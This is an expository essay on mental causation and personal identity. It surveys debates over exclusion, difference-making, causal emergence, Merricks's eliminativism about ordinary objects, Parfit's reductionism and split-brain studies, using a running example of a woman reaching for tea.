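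On this weaker test, the woman's intention and pattern A both caused her reach, and neither excludes the other. She loses nothing, since what matters to her is that her intention is a cause. Woodward also rejects downwards exclusion. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that any account on which mental states compete with their realizers faces counterexamples in which a mental state causes something it is not proportional to. The trembling finger may be one. If patterns B and C could easily have occurred, List and Menzies must deny that the woman's intention to take the tea made her finger tremble, though it would be natural to say it did.

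Jäger (2021) argues in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* that List and Menzies's test also counts some things as causes when it shouldn't. Suppose a box holds two disks, one crimson and one blue, and a scientist pulls out the crimson one at random. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and Sophie would not have pecked. So by the test, the disk's being crimson now makes a difference. But it is strange that the colour of the other disk should affect whether the exact shade mattered to Sophie. Similarly, if the woman would have wanted coffee had she not been in pattern A, then A would count as a cause of her reach.

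Jäger's second objection is about how close a possible world has to be to tie with the actual one. This matters because the cause of the trembling finger changed when we changed how remote patterns B and C were. List and Menzies say that context settles how close is close enough, and that different sciences may have different rules. Jäger doubts that our ordinary use of "if" supports ties at all. Suppose Anna bets Beth that if she flicked the switch, the light would come on. Anna flicks it, and the light comes on. Beth can't refuse to pay by saying that the cable is brittle and the light could easily have stayed off.

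Jäger therefore replaces both conditions. On his account a cause must be *required* for its effect and also *enough* for it:

- A cause is required if the effect would not have occurred had something less specific been present without it. Crimson is not required, because Sophie would have pecked at a disk that was red but not crimson. It doesn't matter whether there was such a disk in the box.
- A cause is enough if nothing more specific is required. Being coloured is not enough, because being red is required.

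He excludes artificial alternatives such as "being red or having a worm attached", which would otherwise make trouble for the first test.

It follows that a state and its realizer can never both be causes of the same effect. If the woman's intention is enough for her reach, nothing more specific is required, so pattern A is not a cause. Jäger concludes that the exclusion principle may well be true if causing is difference-making, but that it does not always favour the lower level. A difficulty for his account is that the disk's being red is not strictly enough for Sophie's peck, because she must also be able to move, and the disk must be close and well lit. The whole cause is a long list of such conditions, and the woman's intention would be one item on a similar list.

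### Does the movement still have a physical cause?

If pattern A did not cause the woman's reach, it is unclear which physical event did. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) therefore argue in *Mental Causation and Exclusion* that downwards exclusion conflicts with causal closure. Menzies conceded that if closure means every physical effect has a physical cause that makes a difference to it, then closure fails whenever a mental state is a realization-insensitive cause. Bermúdez and Cahen think no physicalist can accept this, because physicists would then need to mention minds to explain some physical events.

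Menzies could say instead that closure requires only a sufficient physical state for every physical effect. Pattern A was sufficient for the reach even if it was not the cause. Bermúdez and Cahen reply that we then have to choose how to explain the reach. If we explain it by the intention, we go outside physics. If we explain it by pattern A, we cite something the reach would have happened without, which an explanation should not do.

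He could also say that mental causes are always realization-sensitive, but this would undermine multiple realizability, and with it the usual argument for distinguishing minds from brains.

The weaker reading of closure is more defensible than Bermúdez and Cahen allow. The physiologists' success in tracing movements supports the claim that there is always a physical state sufficient for the effect, but it doesn't show that this state contains only the detail the effect needed.

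*Causal Exclusion and Causal Autonomism* (Cai, 2018) rejects List and Menzies's position overall but describes another way to reduce the conflict. The woman could reach for the cup by moving her hand along many slightly different paths. Her intention can be the cause of the action, reaching for the cup, while pattern A is the cause of the exact path her hand takes. The exact movement then has a physical cause that makes a difference to it, and a physicist can explain it without mentioning her intention. This works only if patterns B and C would have sent her hand along a different path.

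### Changing the mind without changing the brain

Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, raises a problem for philosophers who hope to defend mental causation with Woodward's account. Applied to the woman, his argument runs as follows:

1. Her wanting tea causes her hand to move only if someone could intervene on the wanting and thereby change the movement.
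2. Such an intervention must be independent of every other cause of the movement that does not work through the wanting.
3. By closure, the movement has a physical cause in her brain, and this cause does not work through the wanting.
4. By supervenience, nobody can change the wanting without changing her brain.
5. So no one could intervene on her wanting in the required sense, and it does not cause the movement.

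The argument assumes that the wanting and the brain state are distinct, so a reductive materialist can ignore it. It is also aimed at Woodward's definitions, which List and Menzies do not have to accept, since they compare possible worlds.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed. When we test whether a drug works, we hold the patient's diet fixed because it could have varied separately from the drug. The woman's wanting can't change while her brain state stays the same, so it makes no sense to require that we hold her brain state fixed when we test whether her wanting has an effect. Woodward and others have since revised the definitions to allow for this, and Baumgartner accepts that the revised versions no longer rule out mental causation.

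But Baumgartner points out that many non-reductive physicalists wanted more than this. They hoped experiments could show that minds move bodies, and so settle a dispute that philosophers had pursued by argument alone. If every intervention on the woman's wanting also changes her brain, we would expect her movement to change even if her brain alone caused it, so the experiment cannot show whether her wanting had any effect.

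We can, however, do the reverse experiment, at least in principle, by varying the details of the neurons' firing while keeping the intention the same and seeing whether the reach changes. In Andersen's recordings, the details varied and the overall rates still predicted the reach, which suggests that the details did not matter to where the monkey reached. The recordings are not evidence that the intention contributed anything beyond what its realizers did, but a non-reductive physicalist need not claim that it did.

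### Production

Kim would not have accepted difference-making as an answer, because he thought a cause has to produce its effect. He called production "in many ways a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". Counterfactual dependence means only that without the wanting there would have been no reach, whereas Kim wanted to know what brings the reach about.

List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. Kim borrowed the idea from Anscombe, who treated it as basic. If it means only that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant, although he would not have got pregnant anyway. This reply isn't conclusive, because Kim came to think of production as the transfer of energy or momentum, which is more than a guarantee, so he could deny that the pill produces the man's failure to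 get pregnant.

On that understanding, though, production leaves out many ordinary causes. A plant can die because nobody waters it, even though the missing watering transfers no energy to it. McDonnell notes that accounts of causation as a physical process have trouble with such absences. Unless we are willing to say that neglect never kills a plant, production cannot be the only kind of causation.

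If production is nevertheless the only kind of causation that matters for action, then the woman's neurons produce the movement of her hand, and her intention produces it only if the intention is a state of her brain or its powers are among those of such a state. List and Menzies's theorems do not help here, because they are about difference-making. But the dependence they describe is still real, and Jäger remarks that it has a distinctive role in explanation even if we refuse to call it causation. Her hand went where it did because she wanted tea, in the sense that it would have gone there under many different patterns of firing but not if she had wanted coffee.

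This distinguishes her from Douglas in his cupola, whose orders made no difference to the courthouse clock because it would have boomed even if he had stayed in bed. A dualist cannot draw this distinction so easily, for the reason Bennett gave about pain. If only a law of nature connects the woman's brain to her wanting, her hand might have gone to the cup without the wanting.

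## Can a coarse description of a system hold more causal information than a detailed one?

List and Menzies give a yes or no answer to whether the woman's intention made the difference to her reach, and to whether the exact pattern of her neurons did. In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a theory that gives a number instead. It uses effective information, a measure Tononi had helped develop about ten years earlier. We can score both a fine and a coarse description of the same system, and sometimes the coarse one scores higher.

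### Effective information

The measure relies on entropy, which is uncertainty about an outcome, counted in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have two bits, and a certain outcome has none. To find the effective information of a system:

1. Set the system to each of its possible states, giving every state the same chance, and see what state follows.
2. Average these effects and find the entropy of the average.
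3. Find the entropy of each state's effect separately, and average those entropies.
4. Subtract the average entropy of the effects from the entropy of the average effect.

The result is high if each state reliably leads to its own distinct next state, and low if the next state is mostly random or if many states lead to the same one.

Suppose the woman's brain has only four firing patterns. In A, B and C she wants tea, and in D she wants coffee. From A, B or C her brain moves at random to A, B or C, and from D it always stays in D. If we set her brain to each pattern equally often, all four patterns are equally likely to come next, so the entropy of the average effect is 2 bits. The effects of A, B and C each have an entropy of 1.58 bits, because three outcomes are equally likely, and the effect of D has an entropy of 0. These four entropies average 1.19 bits, and subtracting that from 2 gives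 about 0.81 bits.

Now we group A, B and C together as "wants tea" and call D "wants coffee". Each of these two states always leads to itself, so the effects have no entropy. The average effect is an even split between tea and coffee, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The coarse description therefore scores 1 bit, compared with 0.81 for the detailed one. Hoel and his colleagues call this kind of gain causal emergence.

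Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains the gain by two factors, the number of states and how reliably each leads to an effect of its own. The four-state description of the woman's brain scores only 41% of its 2-bit maximum, while the two-state description scores its full maximum of 1 bit. With seven tea patterns and one coffee pattern, the fine description scores 0.55 bits, and its score falls towards zero as the number of tea patterns grows, while the coarse one still scores 1 bit.

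A coarse description can hold more causal information even when the system follows fixed rules, with no randomness. Hoel gives an example of six logic gates for which a coarse description holds 3 bits and the detailed one holds 2.43. The detailed description scores lower because several states of the gates lead to the same next state. Hoel compares a good coarse description to the codes that engineers use to send messages reliably over a noisy line.

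In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel says that causal emergence is a way to claim that the description of someone as an agent is "really real". A reductionist might say that Romeo's desires only approximate the countless interactions of his atoms, which are the real causes of what he does. If Hoel is right, the desires could have more causal power than the atoms, which would reverse Kim's argument. But the four patterns are an invented example, and a real brain has far too many states for anyone to set it to each in turn, although researchers have looked for causal emergence in brain scans and gene networks.

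### The equal chances

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, a blog post from 2017, called the gain "a normalization issue". If we set the woman's brain to each of the four patterns equally often, she wants coffee one time in four. If we set it to "wants tea" and "wants coffee" equally often, she wants coffee every other time. The two scores come from different experiments, and the gain disappears if we run the same experiment on both descriptions:

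| How often we make her want coffee | Score for the four patterns | Score for the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One time in four | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| One time in two | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel and his colleagues take the fine score from the first row and the coarse score from the second. Aaronson says that when the settings match, the coarse description can never score higher than the fine one, because anyone who knows the exact pattern can work out whether the woman wants tea, but not the other way round.

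The gain disappears even though all the figures in the table are about causes, because they come from setting the brain to a state and seeing what follows. So although one could reply that Aaronson is talking about prediction while effective information is about causes, that difference doesn't explain the result. The Intrinsic Perspective's *A Primer on Causal Emergence* illustrates the difference with swimwear sales in June, which might predict air conditioner sales in July without affecting them.

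Hoel also compares the equal chances to the random assignment of treatments in a trial. But random assignment doesn't require groups of equal size. A drug works equally well whether half or a quarter of the patients receive it, but the woman's score depends on how often we make her want coffee.

Aaronson accepts that higher-level causes exist. For example, he says he scratched his nose because it itched, and he thinks the most orthodox reductionist would agree. But he denies that this is a problem for reductionism.

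Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the equal chances are not part of the system under study. Hoel also uses them inside each group, by treating "make her want tea" as an even mixture of A, B and C. As a result, his measure can favour grouping states that have quite different effects. In one of their examples, grouping two states raises the measure from 0.6787 bits to 0.6788, although the first state returns to itself 70% of the time and the second only 50%. They compare such groups to total cholesterol. If the two main kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects on the heart, then "raise total cholesterol" isn't a single intervention, because the result depends on the mixture.

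They also show that the best grouping can depend on how often an investigator looks. In another three-state system, it is best to group two of the states if we look after every step, but to group none if we look after every second step. If the woman's wanting tea were a cause only for someone who sampled her neurons at the right rate, it would do little to show that she is the author of her reach.

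Eberhardt and Lee prefer to group states only when their effects are the same or nearly so, which is close to Yablo's idea of proportionality. How finely we need to describe a cause then depends on the effect we care about. A goalkeeper who only needs to know whether the ball will go left or right can use a rough description of the kick, but predicting exactly where it will hit the net takes much more detail. By this test we can still group A, B and C, since their effects are identical, and we don't need to assume anything about how often each occurs.

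Dewhurst (2020) objects more generally, in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, that a more informative description of a system does not add a cause to it. Like Baumgartner, he points out that nobody can intervene on what the woman wants without intervening on her neurons. He concludes that when we move to the coarse description, "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". He still thinks Hoel's measure could help to identify what Dennett calls real patterns, since it isn't up to us which description captures more with less detail. Hoel accepts that the lower level fixes the higher one, so it is hard to see how he could avoid Dewhurst's conclusion. The conclusion matters if authorship requires the woman to have a power that her neurons don't supply, but not if it only requires her wanting tea to make a difference.

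### Hoel's revised theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) agrees that a theory of emergence should not depend on equal chances, though he still recommends them. He now starts from the sufficiency and necessity of causes. A cause is sufficient to the extent that its effect follows when it occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect does not follow from the other possible causes. He averages sufficiency and necessity separately over the whole system, then adds the two averages and subtracts 1 to get a score between 0 and 1.

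For the four patterns, the average sufficiency is 0.5 and the average necessity is 0.83, so the score is 0.33. The two groups score 1. Hoel also moves from fine to coarse in steps and counts what each level adds to the score. Grouping only A and B first raises the score to 0.52, so the four patterns contribute 0.33, the partial grouping 0.19 and the full grouping 0.48. In the original theory, only the best level counted, which Hoel came to find counterintuitive. In the newer version, higher levels add to the lower ones instead of overriding them.

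This gain survives Aaronson's correction, because the two groups still score 1 if we make the woman want coffee only one time in four. But the comparison is still slightly uneven. The four patterns score badly partly because they have to determine whether A, B or C comes next, while the two groups only have to determine whether she will want tea. If we ask only about the tea, pattern A is fully sufficient and falls short only in necessity, because B or C would have had the same result. For much the same reason, List and Menzies deny that pattern A caused her reach. So the revised theory is best understood as a way to measure degrees of difference-making, and it will not satisfy anyone who, like Kim, thinks causes have to produce their effects.

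Hoel grants that a coarse description holds no more causal information than a detailed one if every state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to. The fundamental laws of physics might be like that. He replies that only a model of the whole universe could be that free of uncertainty, and that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside, so the idea of a cause would no longer apply. This is a reasonable defence of how scientists talk about causes. But even if it is right, the uncertainty in their models may come only from what the models leave out.

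### "Only what exists can cause"

Tononi is also the founder of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness with a much stronger claim about causes. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, write that "we—not our neurons or atoms" are the cause of our willed actions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's own experience certainly exists, because even doubting it is an experience.
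2. To exist physically is to have causal power, meaning that other things can affect it and it can affect other things.
3. Every experience exists for the person who has it. It is also specific, unified, definite in its limits, and structured. So the physical basis of an experience must have causal power with the same features.
4. Many overlapping sets of neurons could be this basis. Only the most unified one qualifies, which they find by working out how much of each set's causal power would be lost if it were divided at its weakest point.
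5. Only a set of this kind exists in its own right, and only what exists in its own right can be the true cause of an action.

So when the woman decides to reach for the cup, she causes the reach, and her neurons do not. Like Clarke, Tononi and his colleagues start from the unity of consciousness. We see the left and right sides of a room in one experience. Clarke inferred that the thinker has no parts, but they infer that the parts of a brain can form a unity. They also accept a kind of exclusion, but on their account the whole excludes its parts as causes.

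The argument depends on the premise that a thing exists in its own right only if it exists for itself, as a conscious being does. Neurons affect one another, so by the standard in step 2 they exist as surely as the woman does. Someone who sees no difference between existing and existing for oneself has no reason to deny that neurons are causes. Step 3 is also open to doubt, since an experience might be unified without its physical basis being unified in the same way. Tononi and his colleagues say experiments can establish whether the theory is correct. But on their view, however well a computer simulated the woman's brain, it would not genuinely exist or cause anything, and it is hard to see how the computer's behaviour could show this.

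### Laws at two levels

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, want the higher level to make a difference to what the neurons do. They first prove a version of the exclusion worry. Let *x* be the state of the neurons and *X* a higher-level feature that *x* fixes, so that *X* = *b*(*x*). If the neurons' next state depends on both *x* and *X*, we can always replace *X* with *b*(*x*) and get a law that mentions only *x*. The higher-level feature then makes no difference of its own to what the neurons do, even if it is useful for prediction.

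To avoid this, they add something that *x* does not fix. In their model, the higher level contains several networks of neurons and a set of lists, which specify which networks to combine and in what order. The order can change while the networks stay the same. A pair of lists defines an equation, for instance that applying one network and then another gives the same result as applying them in the opposite order. The neurons adjust until the equation holds, much as a heating system adjusts a room to the set temperature. The lists change according to their own law, which plays the role of the "I".

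Ohmura and his colleagues show that in such a system the neurons and the lists affect the gap independently, so the law for the neurons alone does not determine what the neurons do. If the lists had no law of their own, the higher level would again have no causal influence of its own.

The proof assumes that the lists are not part of *x*, but a brain has to store them somewhere. In *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) themselves say that a neural mechanism determines how the lists change. If we count that mechanism as part of *x*, the first proof applies again, and the "I" disappears from the law. They also argue that Kim's argument doesn't apply to their model because he did not consider a higher level made of several elements, but his argument doesn't depend on the number of elements.

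In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi require their model to be translatable into a purely physical one, in which physical states alone determine physical states. The "I" appears as a cause only in the causal description. They treat the difference between cause and effect as basic, without trying to derive it from physics. The model is therefore consistent with physical determinism, but it will persuade only those who already accept that determining something is different from causing it.

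Ohmura and Kuniyoshi compare the neurons' adjustment in the model with fast, automatic thinking, and changes in the lists with slow, deliberate thinking. The woman might reach for the usual tin out of habit, through the fast process, and stop to reconsider through the slow one. But Ohmura and Kuniyoshi have not shown how meaningful goals arise in such a system, and nobody yet knows how to intervene on the lists in a real brain.

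### When a group counts as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use causal abstraction to say when we can treat several agents as one. We can change something in the parts, see what happens and translate the result into coarse terms, or we can translate the change into coarse terms first and see what the coarse model predicts. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if both methods give the same answer for every change that we can translate. Unlike effective information, this definition does not depend on how often we make each change. Hoel objects that a description can pass tests of this kind without contributing anything to a system's causal workings, but Jørgensen and his colleagues claim only that the description is accurate, not that it adds causes.

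They define an agent by its behaviour, as something that responds rationally to its circumstances, given some goal. Anything would meet this definition if its goal could be indifferent to every outcome, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

Jørgensen and his colleagues apply this to a common kind of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses whatever the critic predicts will bring the most reward, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. Neither part aims at the reward itself. They prove, for a program that makes a single choice, that we can accurately treat the pair as one agent that maximises the reward. The whole program can therefore have a goal that neither part has.

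They also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if its parts never change how they respond when things around them change, and if the coarse model keeps every difference in the information on which the group acts. Neurons do adapt, since their connections change as a person learns, so the theorem neither rules out that the woman is an agent nor shows that she is one.

In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute. Jørgensen and his colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, their errors were 89% smaller than if they had assumed that nothing would change. The errors were 95% smaller under a scheme that charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others, but 9% larger when a randomly chosen citizen decided for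 the whole country. The citizens were the same kind of people in each case, so how much a country resembled an agent depended on how it combined their votes.

Jørgensen and his colleagues don't claim that rational behaviour is all there is to agency. Both of their examples begin with parts that already pursue something, such as a citizen with a preferred level of pollution or a critic that aims for accurate predictions. A neuron has no preference between tea and coffee, and nobody has yet given a similar proof for a person made of neurons.

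## Is a person anything beyond her parts, and does her power to act depend on it?

Anyone who asks whether the woman or her neurons moved the cup assumes that the woman exists as well as the neurons. In *Objects and Persons* (2001), the philosopher Trenton Merricks argues that most everyday objects, including statues, chairs, rocks and planets, do not exist. Where we think there is a statue, he thinks there are only microscopic things arranged as they would be if they made up a statue. He calls these things atoms, whatever physics finds them to be. He makes an exception for people, because he thinks they cause things that their atoms do not.

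### The baseball and the window

Merricks (2003), in *Précis of Objects and Persons*, gives the argument for a baseball. Applied to a broken window, it runs like this:

1. The ball, if there is one, is irrelevant to whether its atoms break the window. It is not one of the atoms, it does not work alongside them as a partner, it does not make them break the window, and they do not make it do so.
2. The atoms, working together, break the window.
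3. The breaking does not have two separate causes, each enough by itself.
4. So the ball does not break the window.

The same steps apply to anything else a ball might cause. Merricks thinks that a material object that caused nothing would not exist, so he concludes that there are no baseballs. Step 3 closely resembles Kim's exclusion principle. Merricks grants that effects could have two separate causes, but he thinks we should not accept that this happens every time a ball hits something unless we have no choice.

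Merricks (2003), in *Replies*, answers the obvious objection that we can see baseballs by arguing that our experiences would be no different if there were only atoms arranged like a ball. As an analogy, he notes that some philosophers believe any two things make up a third, so that his neighbour's dog and the tree in his backyard make up another object. None of them claims to know that this object exists from hearing it bark and creak, since we would hear the same sounds if there were only a dog and a tree. He distinguishes his argument from the sceptical worry that we might be brains in vats, because the sceptic describes something that might be going on, whereas atoms really are causing our experiences of balls.

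On Merricks's view, people can still play baseball, because the players need only atoms in the right arrangement. He calls our ordinary beliefs about objects like baseballs false but "nearly as good as true".

### Why people are an exception

If the argument also worked against people, there would be no woman to be the author of anything. Merricks says it does not, because a conscious being causes things through her conscious states, and the features of her atoms and the relations between them do not fix what those states are (that is, consciousness does not supervene on them).

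His evidence is a thought experiment. The woman's atoms other than those in her left index finger do not make up a conscious being, because then there would be two in her chair, and there is only one. If the finger suddenly ceased to exist and nothing else changed, the remaining atoms would have the same features and arrangement as before, but they would now make up a conscious being, namely her. So the arrangement of some atoms does not determine whether they make up something conscious. Merricks also holds that being conscious depends only on what a thing is like in itself, not on its surroundings, so the missing finger cannot explain the difference.

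The philosopher Theodore Sider questions that last step. He suggests that a thing is conscious if it has a certain inner organisation and is not part of something larger with the same organisation. The woman minus her finger has the organisation, but it is part of the woman, so it is not conscious. Merricks replies with a dilemma. If things that merely have the organisation have experiences much like hers, then millions of near-people are sitting in her chair, each lacking a different atom, and she cannot be sure that she is not one of them. If they have no experiences, then a single atom in a finger can make the difference between a full inner life and none.

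Both options are uncomfortable, but the same problem arises for things without minds. A house that lost one brick would still be a house. While the brick is in place, we don't count the rest as a second house, and nobody thinks this gives the brick a special power. We may count conscious beings in a similar way. Merricks would say that we partly decide how to count houses but don't decide whether something is conscious.

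### Do the same steps get rid of people?

Dorr (2002), in *Merricks on the existence of human organisms*, applies the baseball argument to human organisms. Whenever a person causes something, her atoms also cause it, and she is irrelevant to whether they do. His evidence is the success of physics in explaining a great many microscopic events by other microscopic events. Where physical theories don't settle what will happen, the microscopic facts still fix the chances. Physicists have mostly studied particles outside conscious beings, but they also assume that particles on the surface of the sun and in our coffee cups behave as they do in the laboratory. Dorr sees no evidence that atoms behave differently when they belong to someone conscious. So even if consciousness does not supervene on atoms, we still have good reason to think that it does not affect their behavior.

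Merricks replies by imagining ghosts that cause microscopic events but whose actions are not fixed by the microscopic facts. It would be an enormous coincidence if every event a ghost caused also had a microscopic cause. Anyone who believed in the ghosts should therefore deny causal closure, and he says the same about conscious beings. But this reply depends on the argument about the finger, and someone who finds the evidence for closure stronger than that argument can reason in the other direction and conclude that consciousness does supervene on atoms.

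Dorr also considers a 75-kilogram woman who steps on the scales. If her weight causes the reading, so does the combined weight of her atoms. The reading then has two causes, so Merricks can no longer object that baseballs would give an event two causes. If her weight does not cause the reading, then presumably her shape and colour do not cause anyone to see her, which makes her invisible.

Merricks prefers to say that a person's weight causes nothing, and that people cause things only through their mental properties. On this view, when a woman stands on a scale, her atoms move it. We see her because she causes her atoms to be where they are. If she raises her hand, for instance, her atoms then cause us to see a woman with her hand raised. If someone throws her through a window, her atoms break it directly, and she breaks it only through what her mind has done to them.

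The view is consistent, but it has the strange consequence that she really does reach for her cup, while her weight does nothing to the chair she is sitting on. To make her the author of her actions, Merricks, like the emergentists, also has to suppose that particles in her brain behave in ways that nobody has observed.

### What is wrong with two causes?

A less demanding way to hold that the woman exists is to accept that she and her atoms both cause the same effects. Sider (2003), in *What's So Bad about Overdetermination?*, lists possible objections to this and finds little merit in them.

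- It might be impossible. It would be if causation were a kind of fluid, and the atoms used it all up before the ball got any. Nobody defends that theory. On the theories that philosophers do defend, which explain causes by laws, by probabilities or by what would have happened otherwise, the ball and the atoms both qualify.
- It might be a coincidence, as it would be if two independent gunmen were behind every shooting. But a ball depends on its atoms, as a mind may depend on a brain, so it is not luck that they occur together.
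- It might be gratuitous. If one gunman explains a death, we have no reason to suppose a second. Sider accepts this, but says that it only defeats one argument for baseballs, the argument that something has to cause our experiences of them. It does not show that there are none.

Woodward's reply about minds and brains also applies to a ball and its atoms. If we throw the ball wide, its atoms go wide too, and we cannot remove the ball and leave its atoms flying in the same arrangement. So Merricks relies on a comparison that nobody could make when he says that the ball is irrelevant once the atoms are on their way. An interventionist can count both the ball and its atoms as causes.

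Merricks tries to show what is wrong with double causes by imagining that a person's soul causes each of her brain states, although her earlier brain states already cause them. A theory would be better if we could remove this duplication without losing anything. But a soul is an additional thing that might not have existed, whereas once atoms are arranged as a ball, nothing more is needed for there to be a ball.

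Sider also warns philosophers who accept Kim's argument about the mind but dismiss Merricks's argument about balls. If we must always reject a second cause of the same effect, it is hard to see why we should make an exception for things and their parts.

### Is a whole simply its parts?

According to composition as identity, a ball just is its atoms, taken together. This would easily explain why the ball adds nothing to what exists beyond the atoms. It would also undermine the argument about the window at its first step, because the ball and the atoms would be one cause described in two ways. The woman and her atoms would not be competing causes either.

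Merricks objects that a statue can't be identical with its atoms, because it is one thing and they are many. Defenders of this identity reply that we can't say how many things there are until we say what we are counting. Donald Baxter imagines a shopper with a six-pack of orange juice in a checkout line for six items or fewer. The shopper may think he has one item, or six, but he would be astonished if the cashier counted seven.

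The view has more trouble with time. The woman breathes out some of her atoms and takes in others with her tea. If she were identical with the atoms that make her up now, she would have been scattered over fields and oceans a few years ago, and she would still exist long after her death. Sider defends the view that things have parts in time as well as in space, so a defender of composition as identity could say that she is a whole spread out over her life, with yesterday's atoms in an earlier part. But something has to make yesterday's part and today's part belong to the same person, and this matters for authorship because we thank and blame people for what they did earlier.

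### Parfit's answer

Derek Parfit proposed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the ties between a person's parts are mostly psychological. On his view, which he called reductionism about persons, a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected thoughts, experiences and other events. There is no further fact about who she is, such as her having a soul. According to Hidalgo's *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?* (2024), Parfit explained a person's identity over time by what he called relation R. A woman has this relation to her earlier self if she remembers what that person did, still has some of her intentions, or is linked to her by an overlapping chain of such connections. For example, an old woman who remembers nothing of her seventh birthday is linked to the girl she was then if she remembers a time when she still remembered it.

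Parfit added that identity requires relation R not to branch, and the reason is a case he called My Division. A surgeon transplants each half of his brain into a different body just like his own. Two people wake up, and both have his character and seem to remember his life. There are three things we might say about him:

- He has died. But people have survived the loss of half their brain, and it is odd that he should die because both halves survive.
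- He is one of the two people. But nothing favours one over the other.
- He is both of them. But they are two people, and he was one.

Parfit rejected all three and called the question empty. If a chess club splits into a Tuesday club and a Wednesday club, we may ask whether the original club still exists. Someone who knows who meets on which day already knows everything that happened and only has to choose how to describe it.

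Parfit also argued that what happens to the man is about as good as ordinary survival, even though he is identical to neither of the two resulting people, since each continues his plans and memories. He concluded that relation R is what matters to us about our future, and that identity matters only because it normally accompanies relation R.

Authorship seems to follow the same pattern. Suppose the woman decides on Monday to give up coffee, and a surgeon divides her on Tuesday. Both people who wake up remember making the decision and feel bound by it. On Parfit's view, once we know these facts, there is nothing more to learn about which of them is its author.

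An empty question can arise with only one person. In another of Parfit's cases, a surgeon gradually replaces Parfit's cells with copies of the actress Greta Garbo's. After the first few replacements he is still himself, and at the end the person is like Garbo in body and mind. Somewhere in the middle, there is no true answer about who the person is. A defender of souls has to say that Parfit suddenly stops existing when one particular cell is replaced.

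### Real divided brains

Parfit also appealed to real patients. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half mainly sees the opposite side of a scene and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe what can happen when researchers flash "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and neither half combines the words into "hot dog".

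The two hands can also disagree. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a woman whose doctor asked how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and pushed them down. She said her left hand often did things on its own. It is unclear whether she was the author of that push.

In a 1987 essay, Parfit described a simplified version of such cases. A patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When someone asks how many colours there are, each hand writes "only one". When someone asks which, one hand writes "red" and the other "blue". Parfit thought that the patient has two separate streams of consciousness. People who believe in a self usually say that a person's experiences belong together because one subject has them all. If one subject has both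 streams, this does not explain why the experiences in each stream belong with one another but not with those in the other stream. If there are two subjects, neither is the patient. A reductionist can simply say that experiences within each stream are connected in ways that experiences in different streams are not.

More recent research makes it less clear that there are two streams. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review written jointly by researchers who disagree, reports that these patients behave normally in social situations and say they feel unchanged. The patients can also detect and locate a flash anywhere in view, and report it with either hand or in words. In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and his colleagues tested two patients on a wide range of tasks. As in earlier work, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But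 they could recognise single items on either side much better than chance, and it made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in speech. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

One of these patients, known as DDC, took part in a further experiment, reported in *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023). He judged whether two shapes were the same. When the shapes were on opposite sides, he was only guessing, but he was highly confident on 52% of trials. When both were on the same side, he did better than chance but was highly confident on 21% of trials. He could combine information from the two sides when the shapes and a later instruction came one after the other, so that he had to think about each. The researchers suggest that fast, automatic combination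 depends on the fibres the surgeons cut, while slow, deliberate combination can use another route.

Bekir and colleagues then tested four new patients and found the older pattern. In one task, someone touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to show where the touch had been, either on the same hand or at the matching place on the other. A patient who guessed would be right one time in four or five.

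| Patient | Corpus callosum | Right on the same hand | Right on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left at the back | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, though the touch test showed that the hand could feel. There is little data on the other patients, since the researchers often stopped a test when a patient was struggling. The researchers think Pinto's patients may have seemed unified because one half of the brain learned to pass hints to the other, for example through tiny movements of the eyes or face. Pinto and colleagues consider this unlikely because such hints could carry very little information.

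The joint review concluded that the evidence could not settle whether a patient with a divided brain has one conscious point of view or two, and the later experiments have not settled it either. De Haan and colleagues proposed a test that bears closely on authorship. Researchers could ask a patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something, then decode the choice from each half of the brain separately. If the two halves regularly chose differently, it would be hard to argue that the patient was a single chooser.

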